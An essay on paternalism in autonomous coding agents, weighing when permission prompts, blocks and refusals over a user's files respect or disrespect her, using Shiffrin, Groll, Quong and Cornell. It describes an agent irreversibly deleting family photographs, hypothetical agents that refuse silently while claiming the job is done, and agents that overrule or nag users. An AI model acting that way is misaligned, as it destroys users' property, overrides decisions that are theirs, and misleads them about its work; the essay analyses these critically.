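The model might ask the user even when the software doesn't, and both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it her way. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favor autonomy.

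Anthropic also says that Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for a person during long unsupervised tasks, since waiting can waste a lot of time. For example, Claude can ask a question while continuing other work, or make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic treats destructive actions as a special case, because the moment before one is generally when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

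In the disk-space case, this leads to roughly the same results as the argument from scope. If the developer named the folder, Claude may mention that it found no backup and should then delete the photographs. If she asked only for space, Claude should ask before deleting them or free space elsewhere. Silently skipping the folder would violate another part of the constitution, which requires Claude to be open about declining and not to deliver less than the user asked for while pretending otherwise.

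The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Within those limits, the model may push back politely when a request seems to work against the user's longer-term goals, but should respect the user's final decision. For agents, the spec describes an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it should pause for approval. The agent should favour reversible steps and take care to avoid side effects that the user would probably not have approved.

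The two companies therefore give their models similar instructions to speak up and then defer to the user on matters that are hers. OpenAI's idea of an agreed scope is particularly useful for full-auto because the user and the agent settle beforehand when the agent should pause. A developer could agree that the agent will never pause, or that it will pause only for files it can't restore.

These are statements of intent, and models don't always live up to them. Anthropic collected overeager actions from its own staff's sessions, including several that a model following the constitution would not have taken. The products can also encourage behavior that conflicts with the documents. In auto mode, Claude Code nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Most users of the mode want this, but it also makes the model less likely to ask about the photographs, so the user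 relies more on the classifier.

### Vendor, employer and user

A vendor deciding which checks to keep has two interests, neither quite the same as the user's. Bad publicity hurts the vendor when an agent destroys something, as it hurt Anthropic when newspapers reported on Nick Davidov's photographs, so the vendor has a reason to keep checks that most users would drop. It also earns more when people use its agents more, and an agent that never stops to ask gets more done in a night, which is a reason to remove checks that some users rely on. These interests won't necessarily balance at a sensible point.

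The vendor sees failures across a great many sessions, so it knows more than anyone else about how often its agent goes wrong, but it knows less about how people work. Anthropic's own staff liked the 60-second timer, but as one user told Thariq, people outside the company are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised runs. Vendors also change their minds quickly. In late September, Anthropic made some scripted sessions start in auto mode by default, then reversed this in mid-October, so anyone who wrote a script in between had to notice both changes.

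These facts support letting the vendor control defaults and warnings, and requiring it to announce changes before they take effect. They provide weaker support for letting it make the final decision about a user's own files. The vendor also has the right to decline certain work, whether or not it knows the user's interests.

An employer has a more straightforward claim to keep checks in place, because it owns the systems and pays for the damage. In Claude Code, an administrator can forbid bypassPermissions mode. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, a fix in April stopped hooks, small scripts that run at set points in a session, from switching a session into the forbidden mode. In August, Anthropic fixed a fault that had let sessions already in auto mode stay there after an administrator banned it. An employee may find such a ban annoying, but a company that protects its own systems isn't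 treating her as incapable of running her life.

An employer can also loosen the checks, but it has less authority to do so than to tighten them. When it records acceptance of the bypass dialog for its staff, it accepts a risk to its own files, which may be sensible if everyone works in disposable containers. But it can't accept risks on behalf of customers whose records the agent can reach, or on behalf of employees for their private files. If it removes the dialog for staff who work on ordinary laptops, it ought to give them the same information another way.

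When the files are the user's own, she bears the loss, and only she knows what they mean to her. She usually doesn't know how often the agent fails, but the vendor can publish its failure rate. If she has that information, there is little reason to let anyone else make the final decision about her own folders. When a laptop holds both company code and private pictures, the employer should have the final say over the code and the employee over the pictures, so a rule for each folder would work better than one rule for the whole session.

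### Whether an off switch settles the matter

If the user can remove a check, she still has the final say. On Feinberg's model, she remains sovereign and has not yet used one of her powers. The variable that turns off the deletion prompt seems to satisfy even a strict defender of the waiver. The effort it takes is also useful, because someone who looks up an option with "even more dangerously" in its name and sets it before starting the program has shown much more clearly that she means it than someone who presses a key in passing. In August, for example, Anthropic fixed a problem with an offer to make auto mode the default, which had been appearing in unattended sessions where a stray keypress could accept it unread.

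However, the reply holds only for people who can find and use the switch. The off switch for July's 60-second timer existed from the start, but users learned of it from a stranger's comment, so it was no use to most of them. The deletion prompt's switch is documented, but it works only in a terminal, not in the desktop app or the VS Code chat panel. It also doesn't work for anyone who has an "ask" or "deny" rule for shell commands or file edits. A developer who wants the agent to ask before it publishes code, but not before it deletes a folder, therefore has to give up the publishing check to turn off the deletion prompt.

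Anthropic may have reasoned that anyone who keeps some rules wants at least some checks. That is a fair guess about many people, though Mill would have recognised it as a general presumption. In the Hacker News discussion, one user asked for more options than approving everything or approving nothing, such as letting a task run to completion but forbidding deletions. Claude Code's rules already allow some of this, but users have to learn how to write them.

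How much effort it should take to remove a check depends on what the user loses while it stays on. Few people ever want an agent to erase their home directory, and those who do can type the command themselves in seconds, so a switch that takes ten minutes to find is unfair to hardly anyone. The protected-folder prompts of March and April were more disruptive because agents write to those folders during ordinary work. A developer in bypass mode could get the prompt at any time, and the mode had no setting to turn it off until May.

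The steps required to turn off a prompt should help users understand what they would lose. A designer who adds steps in the hope that users will abandon the attempt is making the decision for them, and a long enough procedure would amount to a refusal. Outsiders may be unable to tell which motive a designer had, but he can check by asking himself whether he would mind if every user who read the warning still turned the prompt off.

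## When an override disrespects the user

An override can be mistaken without being disrespectful, as when the agent blocks a deletion in a disposable container because it mistakes copies for originals. An override can also be disrespectful even if it turns out well. Suppose the developer tells the agent to delete the folder by name because she wants the pictures of her marriage gone. The company expects people like her to regret such deletions, so its agent keeps the folder and tells her it has finished. A year later she finds the pictures and is glad to have them. She can still object that the decision was hers and that someone else made it without telling her.

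Several philosophers have theories that would support her. They locate the wrong in different places, however, and so they part ways over milder overrides.

### Whose decision it was

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, argued in 2000 that paternalism need not aim at anyone's welfare. As Groll reports in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), she thinks behaviour can be paternalist if its motive is simply the belief that one knows better, or can do better, than another person in a matter that person has the authority to handle herself. The wrong is to substitute one's own judgment or agency for hers.

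Suppose the developer tells the agent to delete the Photos folder, and it empties a cache instead because it considers that a better way to free space. She gets her space and loses nothing, and the agent may not have been thinking of her welfare at all. It has still substituted its agency for hers, because it replaced her way of doing the job with its own. Dworkin's definition would not cover this case, because it requires a concern for the other person's good.

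Shiffrin's view applies only to matters that belong to the person. The colleagues' pictures in the shared folder aren't the developer's, so an agent that leaves them alone takes no decision away from her. Groll also accepts Shiffrin's argument that refusing to take part in something on grounds of conscience is different from paternalism.

The philosopher Daniel Groll is more interested in how one person's will should figure in another person's reasoning. His main example is Bob, a competent man who needs a feeding tube after a stroke and refuses the surgery. The doctor should not operate. But suppose she decides this by weighing Bob's wish against the benefits of the tube and judging that, on balance, he will be better off if he gets his way. She tells him she won't operate because he doesn't want the surgery. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he still has a complaint, since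 the decision wasn't hers to make.

Groll calls a person's will structurally decisive when it works like an order and excludes other considerations. It is merely substantially decisive when it is one consideration among others and happens to outweigh them. Weighing is right for Carl, another of Groll's patients, who is too confused to understand the risks. His surrogate has to decide what is good for him, and forcing surgery on a frightened man may be worse for him than going without it. She doesn't disrespect Carl by weighing his refusal, but a doctor who does the same to Bob treats a competent man as if he were too confused to decide for himself.

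Two agents could each ask the developer whether to delete the Photos folder, get a yes and delete it, but for different reasons. The first deletes it because she said yes. The second counts her yes as one factor in judging whether the deletion is wise, and might have kept a larger folder even though she had agreed to delete it. She would probably never notice the difference, but only the first agent left the decision to her. A classifier resembles the first agent if it lets a clear instruction lift a block, and the second if it counts the instruction as only one favourable signal among many.

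Groll also considers people who have no view yet. In his example, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to him that anyone might, so she isn't acting against his will, yet he would be very upset to find out. The developer who asked only for disk space is in Ernest's position, because she has no view about a folder she isn't thinking of. An agent can't be following her will whether it deletes the photographs or quietly keeps them. Asking her lets her form a view and have the agent act on it, but it also disregards her settled view that she doesn't want to be asked.

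For Groll, whether setting aside a person's will is disrespectful depends on the reason. He describes two employers who each ban trans fats from the company cafeteria for their employees' good. Eleanor surveys her staff, finds them unanimously opposed, and imposes the ban anyway. Zella introduces the ban because her staff asked for it and she agrees it would be good for them. Neither treats the employees' will as final, but to Groll, only Eleanor seems to do wrong. She acts partly because she thinks her employees are likely to judge badly, even though they are able to judge well. If she had wanted only to cut the company's health costs, she would not have been acting paternalistically.

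By this standard, a company's reason for asking about the photographs determines whether it is correcting the developer's judgment, even if the prompt is identical. It is doing what Eleanor did if it asks because it thinks the developer was rash to turn questions off, but not if it asks because its agent may have misunderstood the request.

Groll is unsure whether this explanation replaces or supplements the simpler one that paternalism is wrong when the other person has the right to decide. The simpler explanation seems to be enough in cases involving the developer's own files. Groll has since argued that hard paternalism always infringes a competent adult's right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for that adult's good. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) replies that he has misidentified the right.

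### What the company believes about her

Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism wrongs a person because it is motivated by the judgment that she can't effectively advance her own interests. In his view, acting on that judgment treats an adult as if she lacked, at least for the moment, the ability to pursue her own good, which diminishes her status as a free and equal citizen even if she loses no options. A company that added an optional safety feature because it thought its users couldn't look after their files would wrong them slightly, though Quong accepts that the benefits could outweigh the wrong.

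This argument seems too quick in two respects. People can have an ability and still make mistakes in using it, and a company that thinks good engineers sometimes misread prompts is only attributing to them a failing everyone has. Equal status also doesn't depend on equal judgment. People differ greatly in how well they manage money or files, and hardly anyone thinks the careless ones count for less. Quong's worry is more convincing if it concerns reputation. If colleagues see in their employer's logs that the software overrules one engineer every week, they may start to think less of her, even if her moral status is unaffected.

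Quong prefers his argument to the older arguments that people are the best judges of their own good and that autonomy is valuable in itself. Sládeček (2024) defends versions of both in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*. He thinks a person's own judgment should be decisive in particular situations, and that an argument from autonomy can allow weak interventions of strictly limited scope. A developer who has named her own folder seems to be in such a situation, and asking her a single question might count as a weak intervention of this kind.

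A company's low opinion of a user may also be correct. In 2016 the philosopher David Enoch asked what could be morally objectionable about a paternalist's belief if it is true and the evidence supports it. According to evidentialism, what a person ought to believe depends only on the evidence, but some philosophers hold that practical stakes can also affect what someone is justified in believing. Enoch argues that this view can't be extended to moral stakes, and he sketches an account of what is wrong with paternalism that doesn't require the belief to be faulty.

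Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, extend the point beyond paternalism. They imagine a person who has been successfully fighting a drinking problem. A colleague spills wine on his sleeve at a reception, and at home his partner smells it and believes he is drinking again. The belief itself hurts him, and he may expect an apology for it. Enoch and Spectre, however, deny that a belief alone can wrong anyone.

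In Anthropic's study, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command. A company that reads the study might believe that the developer would probably approve such a command too. On Enoch's view, holding that belief doesn't wrong her if the evidence supports it, even if the belief is mistaken. Whether the company may act on the belief is a separate question, because it can hold the belief and still follow her setting.

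Groll's distinction explains how that is possible, because an order gives the waiter a reason to act that doesn't depend on whether the order is wise. He admits, though, that this leaves open the hard question of why a paternalist must stand back even when he is right that someone is about to choose badly. Groll says that an answer would need an account of what makes autonomy valuable, which he defers. Feinberg's comparison with a sovereign state is one such account, but a reader can accept Groll's argument without accepting Feinberg's account.

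### What the override says to her

In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell (2015) thinks an act is paternalistic if it appears to provide some benefit and implies that the actor knows better than the other person what will benefit her. It is objectionable when that implication is insulting, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for the wrong in coercion or motives. He writes mostly about law and public policy.

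A well-meant act can still be insulting. In one of Cornell's examples, a father buys his adult daughter a business suit, believing that she will like it, although she has no wish to work in an office. She may reasonably find the gift paternalistic. Similarly, a stranger who tells someone in the street that he dresses badly is being rude even if the remark is true. Cornell can therefore accept that the company has good reason to think the developer is careless and still say that it shouldn't tell her so in a dialog box.

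He also thinks that a person who objects to every suggestion that she might be wrong is being arrogant, since everyone misjudges their own interests sometimes. An isolated intervention, even a forceful one, can be harmless between people who otherwise respect each other. But persistent nagging implies that the other person can't be relied on to run her own life.

This makes wording important in software. The prompt "No other copy of this folder found. Delete it?" is about the folder, while "Many people regret deleting photographs. Are you sure?" is about the developer. A company could write either one with the same motive and the same effect on the deletion. Groll would then have little reason to distinguish them, but on Cornell's view the second is more insulting.

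### When the one who overrides is software

A fixed rule that stops the deletion of any folder without a backup doesn't reflect any opinion of the developer. The engineer who wrote it months ago had never heard of her, and it would stop the engineer too. This suggests that the rule can block a deletion it should have allowed, but can't disrespect her. Shiffrin, Quong and Groll all locate the wrong of paternalism in someone's motives or attitudes, and code has neither, so any disrespect would be the company's.

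But the people at the company may have wanted the rule for different reasons. An engineer may have remembered a customer who lost her photographs, while a lawyer was thinking about claims and a manager wanted to match a rival's product. Cornell raises this problem about a law requiring motorcycle helmets, which some legislators support to protect riders and others to cut health costs or please a donor. He thinks looking for a single intention is hopeless and would judge the law by what it expresses. When one person has mixed motives, Groll is inclined to call an act paternalistic if concern for the other person's good would have been enough to motivate it on its own. A company could ask whether it would have added the check if it had faced no claims and no rivals.

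Someone could answer that a general rule does judge everyone it covers, including this developer. Quong objects that general paternalistic policies fail to distinguish between people who differ, whereas a friend who intervenes can act on what he knows about the person. A developer who has kept three backups for ten years gets the same treatment as someone who has never made one, and she may resent that nobody considered her record.

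A rule's generality can also count in its favour, because a rule for everyone doesn't require anyone to study her weaknesses, while a friend who steps in shows that he has noticed them. Cornell thinks paternalism is more likely to insult when it singles people out, particularly if they already feel that others look down on them. A seat belt law treats all citizens alike, so if the government respects them in other ways, the law may imply only that everyone makes mistakes.

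Cornell seems right about a fixed rule that requires one keystroke from the user. Quong's objection becomes stronger if she has no way to lift the rule, because then no fact about her will ever count. Agents can also single people out. Amazon's prototype added approval steps for users who appeared to be struggling. A language model can do it in a sentence, for example by telling the developer at midnight that she has been working for eleven hours and might want to leave the deletion until tomorrow. She might welcome this from a friend, but she has told the agent not to ask. The agent's message is a comment on her in particular, so the company can't defend it by saying that everyone gets the same one.

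Language models also complicate the claim that software has no attitudes. Groll's criterion concerns the role that a person's will plays in someone else's deliberation, and a model that writes out its reasoning may list the developer's instruction as one consideration among several. Such a model fits the description of Bob's doctor if only the way the reasoning works matters. But it is far from clear that a model can be disrespectful if disrespect requires being able to feel ashamed of it or apologise sincerely.

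The company's responsibility is less doubtful, even for a refusal it didn't plan. In another of Cornell's examples, a park ranger puts up a sign banning climbing on some rocks to protect lichens, without thinking of the climbers who have recently had accidents there. Cornell thinks the sign can still be paternalistic, because people can wrong others in this way through inattention. If paternalism required a motive, an unplanned refusal would be just a product defect, but the company couldn't use that excuse after users had reported the refusal and it had decided to keep it.

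### The five versions sorted

The table compares three responses to the deletion. In the first, the agent asks the developer one question and accepts whatever answer she gives. In a block, the software stops the deletion without asking her, and the agent reports this when it finishes. In a silent refusal, the agent leaves the folder alone but says the job is done.

The agent's likely reason for stopping differs between the versions. When she named the folder, the company's remaining reason is that she may regret the deletion. When she asked only for space, or never chose full-auto, the agent doubts that she wants the photographs deleted. In the container version, it doesn't know whether the originals are safe, and in the shared-folder version, it is protecting her colleagues.

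| Version | One question | Block, reported afterwards | Silent refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named folder | A small wrong or none; the accounts split | Disrespectful | Disrespectful and deceptive |
| Unmentioned folder | No disrespect | Little or none, if she can still order the deletion | The accounts split |
| Container | A mistake | A mistake, unless the block stays after she explains | A mistake she has no chance to correct |
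| Shared folder | No disrespect | No disrespect where it protects colleagues' files | Deceptive, but not paternalistic |
| Default | No disrespect, since she waived nothing | Slight, since she never gave up being asked | The accounts split, and she has more reason to feel misled |

The four accounts come closest to agreeing about a block on the named folder. The developer made a decision that was hers to make, and the company stopped her because it thought she had judged badly. Cornell might excuse an isolated act of this kind between spouses, but a company doesn't know its customers the way spouses know each other, and its rule applies to every such deletion.

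For Shiffrin, Quong and Groll, even a single question about the folder is a minor wrong if the company included it to check the developer's judgment, though she can answer it in a second. Cornell would probably see nothing to resent in one polite question about an irreversible act. People who find such prompts trivial and people who find them galling may disagree about whether the check is disrespectful, rather than about how long it takes to answer.

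These accounts divide differently over the silent refusal when the developer asked only for space. Quong has little to object to, since the agent has made no judgment about her abilities. Shiffrin could object if the agent took itself to know better what to do with the developer's own files. To Groll, keeping the pictures for her sake without consulting her resembles what Sabina did, though he might permit it because it doesn't rest on a belief that she would choose badly. Cornell's account has the most trouble, because it is hard to see how an omission nobody notices can insult anyone. He could reply that an act means what a reasonable observer would take it to mean, whether or not one is present. Even so, this override leaves the developer least able to object, and a theory about insults doesn't explain it well.

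Blocking the deletion is slightly worse when full-auto was the default than when the developer chose it. A developer who turned questions off can hardly complain that the agent didn't ask her first, but one who never chose the mode can, because she would have expected it to ask.

### Whether she knew about the check and can remove it

If the description of full-auto mentions the question, the developer has arguably agreed to it. Shiffrin and Groll would then have little to object to, provided she had a real alternative. If every agent on the market came with the same term, her accepting it would be weak evidence that she agreed to be asked.

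Disclosure does less to address disrespectful attitudes. Eleanor's employees would be no happier if she announced the ban a month ahead and explained that she didn't trust them to eat properly. But the company's explanation may affect how people react. Cornell cites unpublished experiments by Sunita Sah, Dena Gromet and Richard Larrick, which suggest that people object less to nudges when they are reminded of their own weaknesses. A notice that describes common user mistakes might therefore cause less resentment than an unexplained prompt. But people also get used to condescension, so less resentment wouldn't prove that the notice was more respectful.

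An off switch leaves the developer with the final say, but it may not answer the complaint that an override is insulting. In George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, which Cornell discusses, Edward Casaubon leaves his estate to his wife Dorothea on condition that she doesn't marry Will Ladislaw. She remains free to marry him and has enough of her own to live on, but the condition still hurts her deeply because it singles out one man. A prompt that appeared only for users whom the software rated as careless could insult them in a similar way, however easily they could turn it off.

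### Whether it asks again after an answer

Once the developer has said yes, uncertainty about what she wants is no longer a reason to ask. If the agent asks about the same folder again without having learned anything new, either the software lost her answer or the agent disregarded it. Losing her answer is an annoying bug, but it doesn't reflect a judgment about her. An agent that keeps asking until it gets the answer it was built to prefer treats her will as an obstacle, which is wrong under all four accounts.

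An agent can ask the user a second time without disrespecting her if it has new information. Suppose she approves an action on a folder, and the agent then finds that the folder also contains her tax records. She hasn't made a decision about those yet. The second question should mention the records, because a bare "Are you sure?" would look like doubt about her first answer.

Ten questions about ten folders are harder to judge. Each question is different and may be reasonable, but together they bring back the interruptions she switched off. Cornell's contrast between an isolated act and persistent nagging fits this case better than Groll's criterion, which applies to one decision at a time. The software could let her answer once for every folder in the current task. If it has that option but hides it, the questions begin to look like a way of wearing her down.

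### Whether the reason it gives is the real one

Suppose the developer's folder really is shared, and the company says that a block protects her colleagues' files, but it actually added the block because users regret deleting photographs. On Groll's account, the block is still paternalistic because the company is acting for her good without letting her decide, and it has also misled her. Cornell gives a different answer, because on that account what an act expresses depends on the justifications available for it. Protecting colleagues' files is a good justification, and it doesn't depend on doubting her judgment.

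Cornell doesn't count daylight saving time as paternalism, even if the officials behind it had paternalistic intentions. A government may move the clocks because it wants people to get up earlier for their own good. But few people can shift their working day unless everyone else does, so the government can say that it is helping them do together what they couldn't do alone. A substitute reason doesn't always work, though. Defending a helmet law by its savings in public health costs still suggests that riders choose badly, and also that the public cares only because it pays. A company that explained a block by the cost of handling complaints about lost files would sound much the same.

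On this point, the motive accounts are more useful to a designer than Cornell's. The developer uses the stated reason to work out what would lift the block. If the company tells her it is protecting colleagues, she may move their pictures elsewhere and expect the deletion to go ahead. If the block then stays, she has wasted her time and learned the explanation was false.

Admitting a paternalistic reason can also be insulting. Cornell remarks that nobody would tell the Queen of England she has a stain on her clothes, even if it were true. An agent can usually avoid both rudeness and pretence by reporting only that it found no other copy of the folder, which implies nothing about the developer's competence.

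### Whether an undo would have done the job

In many cases the agent could carry out the instruction in a way that can be undone. Nick Davidov asked only for a tidier desktop, but the agent removed family photographs with a command that bypassed the Trash. If it had moved the folder to the Trash instead, he could have restored it, and nobody would have had to answer a confirmation question before the deletion. Software can make this substitution automatically for most deletions, and unlike a question, it also protects users who aren't paying attention.

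A reliable undo also makes the prompt harder to defend, by Cornell's reasoning about available justifications. The best explanation for stopping the developer is that nobody can reverse the deletion. If the company could easily have kept a copy, it loses that explanation, and she may fairly conclude that it wanted to check her judgment.

The disk-space example shows the limits of this approach. Files in the Trash still take up space, so moving the photographs there would not free any. The agent could empty caches first and leave the photographs in the Trash for her to deal with in the morning, but that helps only if emptying the caches frees enough space for the job to continue. It could copy the folder to another drive or an online account before deleting it, but she may have no spare drive, and she hasn't agreed to upload her family pictures.

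Keeping a copy so that a deletion can be undone can also disrespect the user. The developer who wants the pictures of her marriage gone doesn't want the software to keep them for another thirty days. If it does so without telling her, the company has done to her roughly what Sabina did to Ernest, though the result is less welcome. Someone who deletes a client's records because a contract requires it could breach that contract without knowing if the software keeps a copy. The agent should tell the user that it has kept a copy and for how long, and offer a way to erase it at once.

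Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing a password or sending an email. Many mail programs hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, which works well for someone watching the screen. If the developer is asleep, the program would have to hold the message until morning, and delaying an urgent message that long would be the same as blocking it.
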